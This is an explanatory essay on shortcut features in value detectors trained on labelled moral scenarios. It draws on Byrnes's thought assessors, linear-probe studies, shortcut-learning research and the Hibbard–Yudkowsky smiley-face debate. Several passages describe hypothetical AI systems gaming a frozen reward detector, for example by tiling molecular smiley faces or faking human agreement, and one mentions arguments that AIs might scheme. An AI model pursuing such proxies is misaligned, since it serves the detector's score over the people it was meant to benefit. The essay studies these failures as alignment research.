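# Shortcut features in value detectors trained on labeled moral scenarios

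## What a value detector is and what counts as a shortcut

A value detector is a learned component that reads an AI system's internal representation of a situation and outputs a score for something people care about, such as kindness, harm or honesty. To train a kindness detector, people label the scenes or sentences in which somebody is being kind, and a learning algorithm adjusts the detector until its scores agree with the labels. But labels like these nearly always fit several properties at once. If the people in the kind scenes also tend to smile, a detector that has learned to recognize smiles will agree with most of the labels and score about as well on an ordinary test as one that has learned to recognize kindness. Machine-learning researchers call a rule like "smile, therefore kind" a shortcut.

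A shortcut is a nuisance in a spam filter but a more serious problem when the detector's score serves as an AI's reward. The AI then favors plans that raise the score, regardless of what the score measures.

### Brain-like AI and its thought assessors

One such design comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He works on brain-like AI, a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn a model of the world during its lifetime, as he thinks the cortex does, and get its motivation from separate reward circuitry. *Two Subsystems*, the third post in a series he began in 2022 and revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, produces useless output at first and improves with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is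 mostly hardwired from the start and sends reward signals to the learning part. In Byrnes's account, squirrels and humans run vaguely similar learning algorithms, and squirrels end up burying nuts because their brainstems reward it.

The learning part builds a world-model, a large store of unlabeled patterns about how things are and what may happen next. An adult's cortex has a pattern for debt and another for soy sauce, but the genes could not specify in advance which neurons would hold them, so evolution could not wire a reward directly to those neurons. A programmer who wanted to reward an AI for honesty would face the same problem.

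Byrnes proposes a set of predictors he calls thought assessors, which learn by supervised learning, from examples paired with the right answer. In his account of the brain, the steering part supplies that answer a moment later. One assessor learns to predict a sweet taste, another goosebumps, another tears, and each can draw on anything currently active in the world-model. After enough experience, just thinking of kittens shivering in the rain will trigger the assessor for tears. Hundreds or thousands of these predictions form a scorecard in a fixed format, which hardwired circuitry can use even though it has no access to the concept of a kitten. A thought judged good persists and can lead to action, while the brain drops one judged bad and produces another.

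As neuroscience, the theory is a hypothesis. A researcher who explained it in the magazine Asterisk called it "far from validated in its details" but cited some evidence for it. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types sits in the regions that Byrnes assigns to steering, and fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the fly's learning center. The biology matters less for value detectors than it might seem, because engineers could build an AI on this plan even if the brain works differently.

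### The labeled-video proposal

Goosebumps are of no use to an engineer, who can choose other things for the assessors to predict. Byrnes suggests assessors for thoughts such as "this plan involves me being helpful", "nobody gets hurt" or "this will lead to human flourishing". These are value detectors. But a body supplies its own right answers about goosebumps, and nothing supplies them about flourishing, so people have to. His suggestion runs roughly as follows:

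1. The AI watches a great many YouTube videos. Its world-model develops as it learns to predict what it sees and hears.
2. People mark the videos second by second, wherever there is a good example of human flourishing or somebody speaks the words "human flourishing". They can do the same for honesty, harm and so on.
3. The marks act as right answers for the corresponding assessor. Training strengthens its links to world-model activity that helps to predict a mark and weakens the others.
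4. When the AI is ready for work, the engineers switch off the marks and freeze the assessors, so that the links stop changing.
5. The AI goes out into the world and receives reward in proportion to how strongly each of its thoughts activates the frozen assessor.

With several assessors, the engineers also need a way to combine the scores. Byrnes thinks adding them up is probably a bad idea, because an extremely high score on one could outweigh disastrous scores on all the others. He would rather use a formula with steeply diminishing returns, or minimum thresholds.

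A value detector can learn shortcuts because its training depends only on which patterns were active when a label appeared. Byrnes expects the detector to link most strongly to the world-model's concept of human flourishing, if it has one, and more weakly to related concepts like happiness and wisdom. That could be right, but if most of the labeled scenarios happen to be sunny or contain laughter, the strongest link could be to sunshine or laughter instead.

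Byrnes offered the idea as brainstorming. He has called the flourishing version "lousy", though with a better than zero chance of working after much more thought. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he wrote that plans of this type have "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". His main worry there is an AI that keeps learning after its desires are in place. Elsewhere he adds that videos show other people's honesty and never the AI's own. The labeled videos still deserve attention, partly because Byrnes expects that anyone building a brain-like AI would immediately think of something like them.

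### Linear probes, the nearest thing that exists

Nobody has built a brain-like AI, so nobody can train one on labeled videos and see what its assessors pick up. Researchers can do something similar with language models. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

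Here the h's are the activations. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that sentences labeled "kind" score above zero and the others score below zero, but it does not change the language model. The language model serves as the world-model and the probe as the assessor.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to see what a network's middle layers contain, and observed that the classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a linear probe tests for information that is explicit in the activations, whereas a more flexible classifier might compute something new. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that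 it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector 1, and a perfectly reversed one 0.

A value detector can be trained on little data. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. There was one probe for each category of moral concern in a psychological theory, such as care versus harm or fairness versus cheating. Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence matched for length, structure and topic. At its best layer, every probe classified all the held-out sentences correctly.

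The six probes may be working value detectors, but their scores are weak evidence for it. The test sets held 8 to 16 sentences, and even 16 right out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. A probe on this model also fits 2,049 parameters to 64 examples, so in general infinitely many weightings reproduce the labels exactly. Reblitz-Richardson found that the six probes partly point in a common direction, but he does not settle whether that shared part reflects morality or just emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to have both.

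Probes can also supply reward, which brings them closer to Byrnes's frozen assessors. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had a stronger model with web search judge factual claims made by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce the judgments. Further probes learned to grade Gemma's attempts to retract or correct its false claims, and their scores became the reward in a round of reinforcement learning. Throughout that training the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, never the changing one. The finished system, with the probes still monitoring its output and choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections, produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself becoming more accurate. Most of the rest came from putting corrections into the text as the model wrote it. So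 frozen detectors can feed a reward and do some good, at least where a web search can settle what the right label was. No search settles whether an act was kind. (These probes, incidentally, use a somewhat richer design than a plain weighted sum.)

The likeness is imperfect. A language model's knowledge comes mostly from predicting text and is fixed once training ends. A brain-like AI would keep learning, so a frozen assessor would be reading a world-model that keeps changing. Byrnes thinks that, for alignment, brain-like AI has somewhat more in common with the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with language models. Probe experiments therefore bear mainly on one stage of his proposal, in which a simple readout learns from labels what to detect in a representation it did not build. Even for that stage, the experiments may make the proposal look better than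 it is. Prasad and colleagues point out that a more expressive reward model has more ways to fit the same limited data, and a real thought assessor could be much more expressive than a weighted sum.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the objects were moved, because it had learned their positions and ignored their shape.

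Their definition distinguishes two kinds of test. In the first, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, such as a randomly chosen fifth of the dataset. In the second, they differ systematically from the training examples. A rule that fails the first kind of test has only memorized the training examples. A shortcut is a rule that passes the first kind but fails the second, while the intended solution passes both. The people who set the task decide which solution is intended, so no rule is a shortcut in itself, and position would have been a good rule to learn if the researchers had wanted a detector of corners.

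The failure can stay hidden for a long time. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in chest scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

Testing a detector on different data reveals a shortcut only if the new data breaks the link between the cue and the label. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found cases in question answering where a model's score on a different dataset was largely independent of how much it relied on shortcuts. For example, if a kindness detector relies on smiles, testing it on films instead of YouTube videos will reveal little if the kind people in films also smile.

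Suppose 500 of 1,000 scenes show a kind act, and people smile in 95% of the kind scenes and 5% of the others. Then 475 kind scenes have a smile and 475 unkind or neutral scenes don't. The other 50 are conflict cases, where the smile doesn't match the label. Half of these are kind scenes without a smile, and half are unkind or neutral scenes with one. We can compare two detectors on these 1,000 scenes. One responds only to smiles, and the other responds to kindness but is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not anyone smiles.

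| Test scenes | Smile-only detector | Imperfect kindness detector |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training scenes | 95% correct | 90% correct |
| Smiling unrelated to kindness | 50% | 90% |
| Conflict cases only | 0% | 90% |

The smile-only detector's AUROC also falls from 0.95 to 0.5 to 0. An engineer who picked the detector with the better score on held-out scenes would pick the wrong one. Giving a single detector both readings doesn't fix this. Suppose a scene has a smile but a negative kindness reading. Among scenes like the training scenes, about two in three with that combination are kind (0.95 × 0.1 against 0.05 × 0.9), so a detector trained to maximize accuracy will still label the scene kind.

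Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. It proposes its own, which compares two features by how a model performs on conflict cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, and in use it must carry none. This definition fits the imperfect kindness detector well, because a smile adds information when the detector reads kindness unreliably. It fits less well if the detector can read kindness perfectly and the labels are right. A smile then adds nothing, so the definition doesn't count it as spurious, although a detector could still end up relying on it. The looser definition by Geirhos and colleagues covers both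 situations, so it is more useful for value detectors.

It also matters whether the training scenes contain any conflict cases. Remove the 50 from the example, so that everyone in a kind scene smiles and nobody else does. The correlation is now complete. A perfect kindness detector and a smile detector both score 100%, and so they will on any number of further scenes from the same source. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put this in terms of the set of all rules whose error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε:

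F^ε = { f : error(f) ≤ ε }

When the correlation is perfect, the smile rule belongs to this set however small ε is, and held-out data from the same source cannot distinguish it from the kindness rule. In their example, every photographed cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background will both label all of these photographs correctly, but they will disagree about a cow in the desert.

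With the 50 conflict cases put back, the correlation is incomplete, and the smile rule drops out of the set once ε falls below 0.05. Real data is often like this. Lee and colleagues mention a collection of chest X-rays in which many, but not all, of the patients with a collapsed lung already have the drain used to treat it. In such datasets, the labels contain evidence against the shortcut, but only in a minority of the examples. A detector that gets all 50 conflict cases wrong still scores 95%.

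## The view that labeled examples cannot fix a value

The idea of training an AI's motives on labeled examples is older than Byrnes's videos. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed it in a 2001 magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*. He thought laws for such machines, like Isaac Asimov's rules for robots, would always be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines emotions instead, especially love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they aren't.

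This is effectively a frozen value detector. Hibbard saw some of the danger and warned against reducing a machine's values to one number such as average happiness, which might reward the machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the detector could score the wrong thing, which a better way of combining scores would not fix. In a mailing-list exchange, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he told Hibbard that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the detector as well as happy people would. He set out the argument at length in *Magical Categories* (2008).

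### More concepts than labels

The argument starts by counting possible concepts. An earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), uses an example adapted from a textbook, in which a program must learn which days are good for tennis. Each day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. A concept, in the machine-learning sense, is a rule that sorts every possible day into good or bad, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible concepts.

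Each newly labeled day eliminates half of the remaining concepts. After n different days have been labeled, 2^(24−n) concepts are left, and exactly half of them count any given unlabeled day as good. So a program that gave all the concepts equal weight would learn nothing about the last day from the first 23. The number of possible concepts is far larger for pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups.

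A program can therefore learn from examples only if it has an inductive bias, meaning that it ignores most concepts from the start or treats some as likelier than others. Suppose the tennis program considers only rules that fix some attributes and leave the rest open, such as "sunny and warm, with any humidity and any wind". This restriction cuts the 16.8 million concepts to 109, including the rule that rejects every day. With 40 two-valued attributes, a program of this type would need only about 64 labels if each one eliminated half of the remaining rules, while a program with no bias would need more than a trillion. However, the biased program can never learn "sunny or warm", because its rule format cannot express it.

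Even a strong bias can leave open which feature makes a day good. In the essay's example, the program has seen two good days, both sunny and warm, and one bad day, rainy and cold. Six of the 109 rules still fit, including one that accepts all sunny days and another that accepts all warm days. The labels can't distinguish these two rules because sunshine and warmth are completely correlated in the examples. A labeled sunny, cold day would distinguish them.

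### The molecular smiley face

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Hibbard's detector. He imagines an AI that learns "smile" from eleven labeled pictures. Three are smiles, and the other eight are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Years later, as a superintelligence, it encounters another smile, some galaxies and two smiley faces built out of molecules. A rule that counts only the human smiles as positive fits all eleven labels, and so does a rule that also counts the molecular smiley faces. The correct rule is the one the AI's makers wanted, but its inductive bias determines which one it has learned.

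Hibbard had replied that a superintelligence would never be fooled by a molecular smiley face. Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program can compare them pixel by pixel. The AI could know exactly how the smiley face differs from a person and still score both as smiles.

Adding pictures of smiley faces labeled negative would deal with this example but not with a tiny, lifelike sculpture of a face, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could think of most of the borderline cases in advance. He also thinks that the boundary depends on the purpose of the classification. A person sorting artworks would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but wouldn't want an AI to fill the galaxy with painted smiles. People use everything else they care about to make these distinctions, mostly without noticing, so they underestimate how much a detector would have to learn.

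He also objects that even a detector that perfectly matched Hibbard's own idea of a smile would be unsafe, because a powerful AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. That seems right, but it is an objection to choosing smiles as the target. It would apply no matter how well labels could teach a concept, so it doesn't support the claim that labels can't teach one.

### Questions nobody has faced yet

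Adding a label also requires people to know what the label should be. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who died in 2005 after years of litigation over whether to remove her feeding tube. He imagines an AI that learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so whoever labeled the pictures never had to think about whether withdrawing it is murder. Yudkowsky writes that such considerations "cast no shadow on the training data". Because they played no part in producing the labels, no learner can recover them from the labels.

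This part of the argument depends least on what kind of learner is involved. It leaves a way out, since a value detector reads a world-model that may have absorbed much moral argument from elsewhere. But people disagreed bitterly about Schiavo, so it isn't obvious what a correct score would have been, and a frozen detector would output some score anyway. Under Byrnes's plan, the engineers freeze the detectors before the AI starts work, so the detectors would apply to every new moral question a boundary that nobody had drawn with it in mind.

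One alternative is to keep the detector learning. Hibbard suggested in 2004 that the machine keep updating how it recognizes happiness, with people's agreement as the reinforcement. Yudkowsky (2006) discusses this suggestion in *Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard. He thought the same problem would arise with agreement, because the AI could manufacture things that resemble people agreeing. Hibbard's *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) is a later note on his original column.

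### The tank story

Yudkowsky retells a story that has circulated in AI for decades to show how a detector can go wrong. The US Army wants to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers collect 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train a neural network on half of each set. The network sorts the other half perfectly. Then the Pentagon tries it on new photos, and it does no better than chance. All the tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

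Yudkowsky presents the tank story as a parable that may or may not be true, and it probably isn't. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, collected the known versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original report. The versions contradict each other on nearly every detail. In some, the network learned to distinguish the time of day, and in another, it learned the difference between two rolls of film. An early printed version, in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), calls the story a "legend" and says the tanks were out on the sunny days.

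The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in the 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had checked. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described a real tank-recognition project in 1964 and reported no such failure. The project's image processing seems to have removed differences in overall brightness.

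The tank story illustrates complete correlation well, but it is worthless as evidence, and the pneumonia detector that learned to recognize hospitals is a much better example. Branwen also argues that the damage is usually less severe than in the story. In a 2011 study he cites, a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when researchers tested it on a different collection of photos, which is a serious loss but still above chance. Yudkowsky exaggerated when he told Hibbard that a "galactic-size" network would have given exactly the same result. The photos in the story fit both rules, so a different network might have learned to recognize tanks.

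### Equal scores, different rules

Dreyfus and Dreyfus had pointed out that networks can agree on every training case and still respond quite differently to new ones, depending on details such as their initial connection settings. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provided better evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which measured how much this matters in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

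The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies had almost identical accuracy, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

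In another experiment, researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. Each version then rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model without gender stereotypes would rate both pairs about equally. The 100 versions did almost equally well on the standard test, where their ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so how much each version relied on the stereotype was largely a matter of chance.

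The closest case to a linear probe comes from genetics. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict the pressure inside a person's eye. Many genetic variants occur in clusters that are nearly always inherited together, so each model could use a different variant from each cluster, much as a kindness detector could use a smile or a friendly voice. The models performed about equally well on new British participants, but their results varied far more on the non-British group. A model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

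These models are old, but the results still matter here. Identical training produced different faults in these experiments, whereas we would expect detectors trained in the same way to share a fault when the cue adds information, as the smile did for the imperfect kindness detector. Accuracy on the sentence task was only weakly related to stereotyping, so a model didn't need the stereotype to do well. This is encouraging because it means some detectors rely less on the cue and score just as well, but we can't identify them from the ordinary test score.

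### What the counting proves

Counting alone establishes that labels never determine how a detector will score an unlabeled scene, and that some unintended rule always fits the labels. It doesn't make an unintended rule likely. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show why with ordinary addition. In an experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

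19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

and almost every one of them gives wrong answers nearly everywhere else. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would have had essentially no chance of learning to add. It got new sums right anyway.

Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments mistakenly treat all possible outcomes as equally probable. They were criticizing the argument that future AIs will probably scheme against their developers, but the same criticism applies here. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of such arguments, which always includes a proviso that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. What we know about a learner's bias can be such a reason. The counting also applies to cats and arithmetic as much as to kindness, so it can't explain why values in particular should be hard to teach.

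Yudkowsky's essays mostly avoid this mistake. He uses the huge number of possible concepts to show that what a learner learns depends almost entirely on its bias, and then says that the bias "may not match what the user has in mind". That much is hard to dispute. But he also concludes that building a safe AI requires going beyond human-labeled data altogether. That conclusion depends on a stronger claim, that the bias will differ from ours at the boundaries that matter and that adding labels won't correct it. He supports this claim by appealing to the complexity of human values and offers no measurements of what learners do.

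The success with addition doesn't refute the premise either. The new sums came from the same source as the training examples, and a smile detector would also pass a test drawn from the same source as its training examples. A bias toward regular patterns rules out most bizarre concepts, but "smiling" and "kind" are both regular patterns. Two plausible rules are enough to cause the problem, however many implausible ones are ruled out.

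Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that a network would need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections, and even a human's socialization, to share our sense of what counts as the same kind of thing. This requirement now looks far too strict, since networks with none of these recognize cats and tanks so well. It could still hold for kindness, because people's judgments of kindness depend so much on upbringing.

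The figure of 2^(2^65,536) also doesn't apply to a value detector, because it counts every way of sorting raw pixels. A value detector gets its input from a world-model that has already organized the pixels into people, faces and actions, and a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of that input. With few labels, though, many rules still fit despite this restriction. Probes like Reblitz-Richardson's, which have far more weights than training sentences, can generally fit any labeling of those sentences, even a random one. Which rule a probe learns then depends on how the training method breaks ties and which patterns are prominent in the world-model. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that forming reliable deep abstractions may be the key to intelligence. If he was right, the concept people intended could be among the prominent patterns.

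## The view that a good world-model already holds the right concept

Hibbard had made a rougher version of Legg's argument two years earlier, in reply to Yudkowsky's scenario of molecular smiley faces. In a 2006 email, he wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, people will also be able to build recognizers of faces, voices and body language that are more accurate than humans. He complained that the tank story was about one kind of neural network, which he had never proposed to use. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the smiley-face scenario contradictory because it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

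Legg, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, supported the idea with a formal measure of intelligence he had helped devise, which rates an agent by how well it achieves goals across a huge range of environments. He argued that a machine needs deep, reliable abstractions to do well on this measure, so a superintelligent machine must have very good ones. But he thought Hibbard's choice of goal was "too shallow to reflect the underlying intent". A machine with that goal might still fill the world with happy faces, even though it could tell them apart from happy people.

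Yudkowsky gave Legg the same answer he had given Hibbard, that being able to tell things apart doesn't settle which of them count as smiles. His new example was a person who has lost half their face to burns, whose smile is also unusual. He agreed that deep abstractions matter, but denied that any given example has a single correct one. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and something people buy and sell, and a label stuck on an apple fits all three. He added that Legg's point hurts Hibbard's proposal, because a machine that never confuses smiles with happiness will go on pursuing smiles if it is rewarded for them.

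Sixteen years after the essay, the researcher Alex Turner tried the smiley-face question on a language model, which answered correctly. He took this as evidence against Yudkowsky. Other readers replied that Yudkowsky had always expected a capable AI to know what people mean, and that he worried about getting it to act on that knowledge. They have a point about what Yudkowsky expected, but Turner's result matters more for value detectors than their reply suggests, because a value detector reads the AI's knowledge. If the AI already has that knowledge, engineers may only have to find it.

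### Choosing among existing concepts

The strongest case for labeled examples is that they only have to pick out kindness from the concepts the world-model already contains, rather than define it from scratch. If there are a million such concepts and each label rules out half of those remaining, 20 labels would be enough, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. And if the AI's concept of a happy person already excludes sculptures, nobody would have to label a lifelike sculpture of a face in advance.

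However, the million concepts surely include "smiling" too. If smiles and kindness are completely correlated in the labeled scenes, no label will rule out "smiling", as with Yudkowsky's apple.

Byrnes takes a middle position. In 2023 he published a plan for brain-like AI that he called mediocre but the least bad one he knew. By mediocre he meant that it might lead to a future much better than today's world, though nowhere near the best possible one. He introduces it with a person who becomes a moon enthusiast after hearing their greatest hero say that the moon is awesome. In Byrnes's account, the person's brain has attached a high value to the concept "moon", and thoughts that include the moon inherit some of that value. The value of the thought of a moon poster on the wall is roughly a weighted average of the values of the moon, posters on walls, white circles on black backgrounds, and so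 on. So the person may start to collect moon trading cards or apply to become an astronaut.

He would do the same to an AI with the concept "human flourishing". He argues that an AI that has learned from a lot of human language will have this concept, because it has to understand what people mean by those words. The engineers would find the neural activity that goes with the concept and give it a very high value, and they might set the value of everything else to zero, at least at first. Labels matter less here than in Yudkowsky's examples, since they only help to locate a concept the AI already has.

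The plan works better for some values than for others. Byrnes chose flourishing partly because people can recognize it in real situations. One reader suggested targeting the total well-being of all sentient beings instead, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes considered this a complicated thought with several steps, whereas his method needs a single concept in the world-model. By this standard, kindness and harm look like reasonable candidates, but a carefully worded ethical theory does not.

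### The words and the concept

The simplest way to find the concept is to record which neurons are active when somebody in a YouTube video says "human flourishing". Byrnes concedes that those neurons might instead stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing", or even for a person saying them in a YouTube video. He says engineers should therefore treat the neurons as a candidate and do extra work to confirm it, for example by studying when the neurons are active and what they connect to.

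To check whether neurons represent flourishing or just the spoken phrase, an engineer might show the AI a thriving village where nobody says the phrase, then a politician who says it over footage of a famine. Neurons for flourishing should respond to the village and only weakly to the politician, while neurons for the phrase should do the opposite. The engineer could also examine the neurons' connections, since a concept of flourishing should be linked to health and friendship, and a concept of the phrase to voices and the sound of the words.

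This is a sensible answer, but it makes the plan depend on conflict cases like the village and the politician, and somebody has to suspect the cue before they can test for it. If the AI sees both cases on video, they also leave Byrnes's third possibility open. He thinks it particularly important for the AI to learn that the real world is real and that YouTube videos are not, which he says might take some training with a robot body. That could put a careful developer at a disadvantage against less careful ones.

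Another of his ideas might help detect cues that nobody suspects. He suggests training some 30,000 extra thought assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, to be used only for testing and monitoring, with no effect on the AI's reward. An engineer could then look for words whose assessors rise and fall with the one for flourishing. If "sunshine" were among the closest matches, that would be a warning. But the extra assessors would learn from labels too, so the one for "sunshine" might have picked up something else, such as beaches.

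Byrnes says he is mildly skeptical of the plan but goes back and forth, and he doesn't claim that any of this is safe. He contrasts his view with that of Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, who he thinks is at least 90% confident that attempts like this would not get anywhere near the intended goal.

### Natural abstractions

The argument from language shows that the AI will have some concept to go with the words, but not that this concept has the same boundaries as ours. A hypothesis from the alignment researcher John Wentworth would help show that the boundaries match. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposes that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself. According to the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts that people use, and many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the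 same ones.

Wentworth's example is daytime. If you measure the light outside your house and find that it's bright, you can be fairly sure that it's also bright outside your office. The same information is available in many places, and we call it "daytime". The concept would be useful to any learner that had to predict light levels. Kindness might work similarly. A kind act affects what the recipient says and does later, how other people treat the person who did it, and what gossip goes around. A smile is less useful for predicting these things. If so, a system that learns by prediction would benefit from representing kindness separately from smiling, whether or not anybody labels it.

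John Wentworth, the main proponent of natural abstractions, made a related argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He wrote that a model that predicts the world well enough must include human values somewhere, because people are part of the world and their values affect what they do. He thought the hard part would be pointing to those values inside the model. He gave this route to a well-behaved AI about a 10% chance of working, and only 10–20% even assuming the model ends up with a simple representation of human values.

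Others doubt that a world-model will contain the right concepts at all. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis, and quotes him as writing that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use. This claim is much stronger than the one in the reply to Legg, where it was granted that a superintelligence would have deep abstractions and the question was which of them would count. If the stronger claim is true, there is no suitable concept for a detector to read, so better labels won't help.

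Byrnes has different doubts. He first took Wentworth to be trying to define concepts in terms of objects located in three-dimensional space, and objected that honesty and the efficiency of a solar cell don't fit that description. Wentworth answered that natural abstractions, such as daytime, don't need a location, which seems to deal with the objection. Byrnes then asked what happens with something new, such as an em, a digital emulation of a human brain. Somebody deciding for the first time whether to care about the welfare of ems will look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts about ems trigger an innate feeling of care. On this view, the boundary of the value depends on human reactions, and the structure of the outside world can't supply it.

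Wentworth replied that the AI needs to model human reasoning well enough to work out how much people would value an em, but doesn't need to have those feelings itself. He expects, though not confidently, that whatever generates human values can be separated from the rest of human thinking. That may be true, but it requires much more of the world-model than a concept of daytime does. It also doesn't help a simple detector frozen before anyone had considered ems, unless the detector happens to read the AI's prediction of what people would conclude.

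Byrnes does see one hopeful sign. Software can learn to translate between two languages without any example translations, by matching the structure of one to that of the other. He takes this as an indirect hint that parts of two world-models with matching structures probably describe the same thing.

### What a network represents and what it uses

People in this debate have conflated the claim that the AI represents the intended concept with the claim that a detector trained on labels will detect it. An experiment with pictures of birds shows how the first claim can be true when the second is false.

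Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. The other 240 of the 4,795 pictures are conflict cases, in which the bird and background don't match. The researchers graded each network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

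In one test they removed the conflict cases, so that the correlation was complete, and trained a network on the remaining pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they gave the same network birds on a plain gray background, the figure rose to 94%, about the same as for a network trained on balanced pictures. The network could recognize the birds well, but it relied heavily on the background when there was one.

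The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers, so it works like a linear probe. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and replaced the last one with a new one trained on a small set of pictures in which each bird appeared equally often on each background. For Waterbirds, they used roughly 500 pictures to set weights for 2,048 features, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They did the same with handwritten digits whose color usually indicated the answer, and with online comments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the cue is a mention of a group, such as women or Muslims. The table gives the worst-group accuracy before and after retraining.

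| Task | Cue | Incomplete correlation in the network's training data | Complete correlation in the network's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 31.9% → 89.9% |
| Handwritten digit | Color | 40.8% → 91.6% | 0% → 77.3% |
| Toxic comment | Mention of a group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 8.4% → 66.5% |

(The digits in the incomplete case had a 95% correlation with color.)

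These are large improvements from changing only the readout. On Waterbirds, average accuracy on the original mix of pictures fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, so the worse detector again had the higher ordinary test score. Toxicity is the closest of the three to a value, and its detector improved too, but to a much lower level than the bird detector. With complete correlation, the retrained detector still got about a third of the worst group wrong. The features for toxicity may be poorer, or the people who labeled the comments may have disagreed more.

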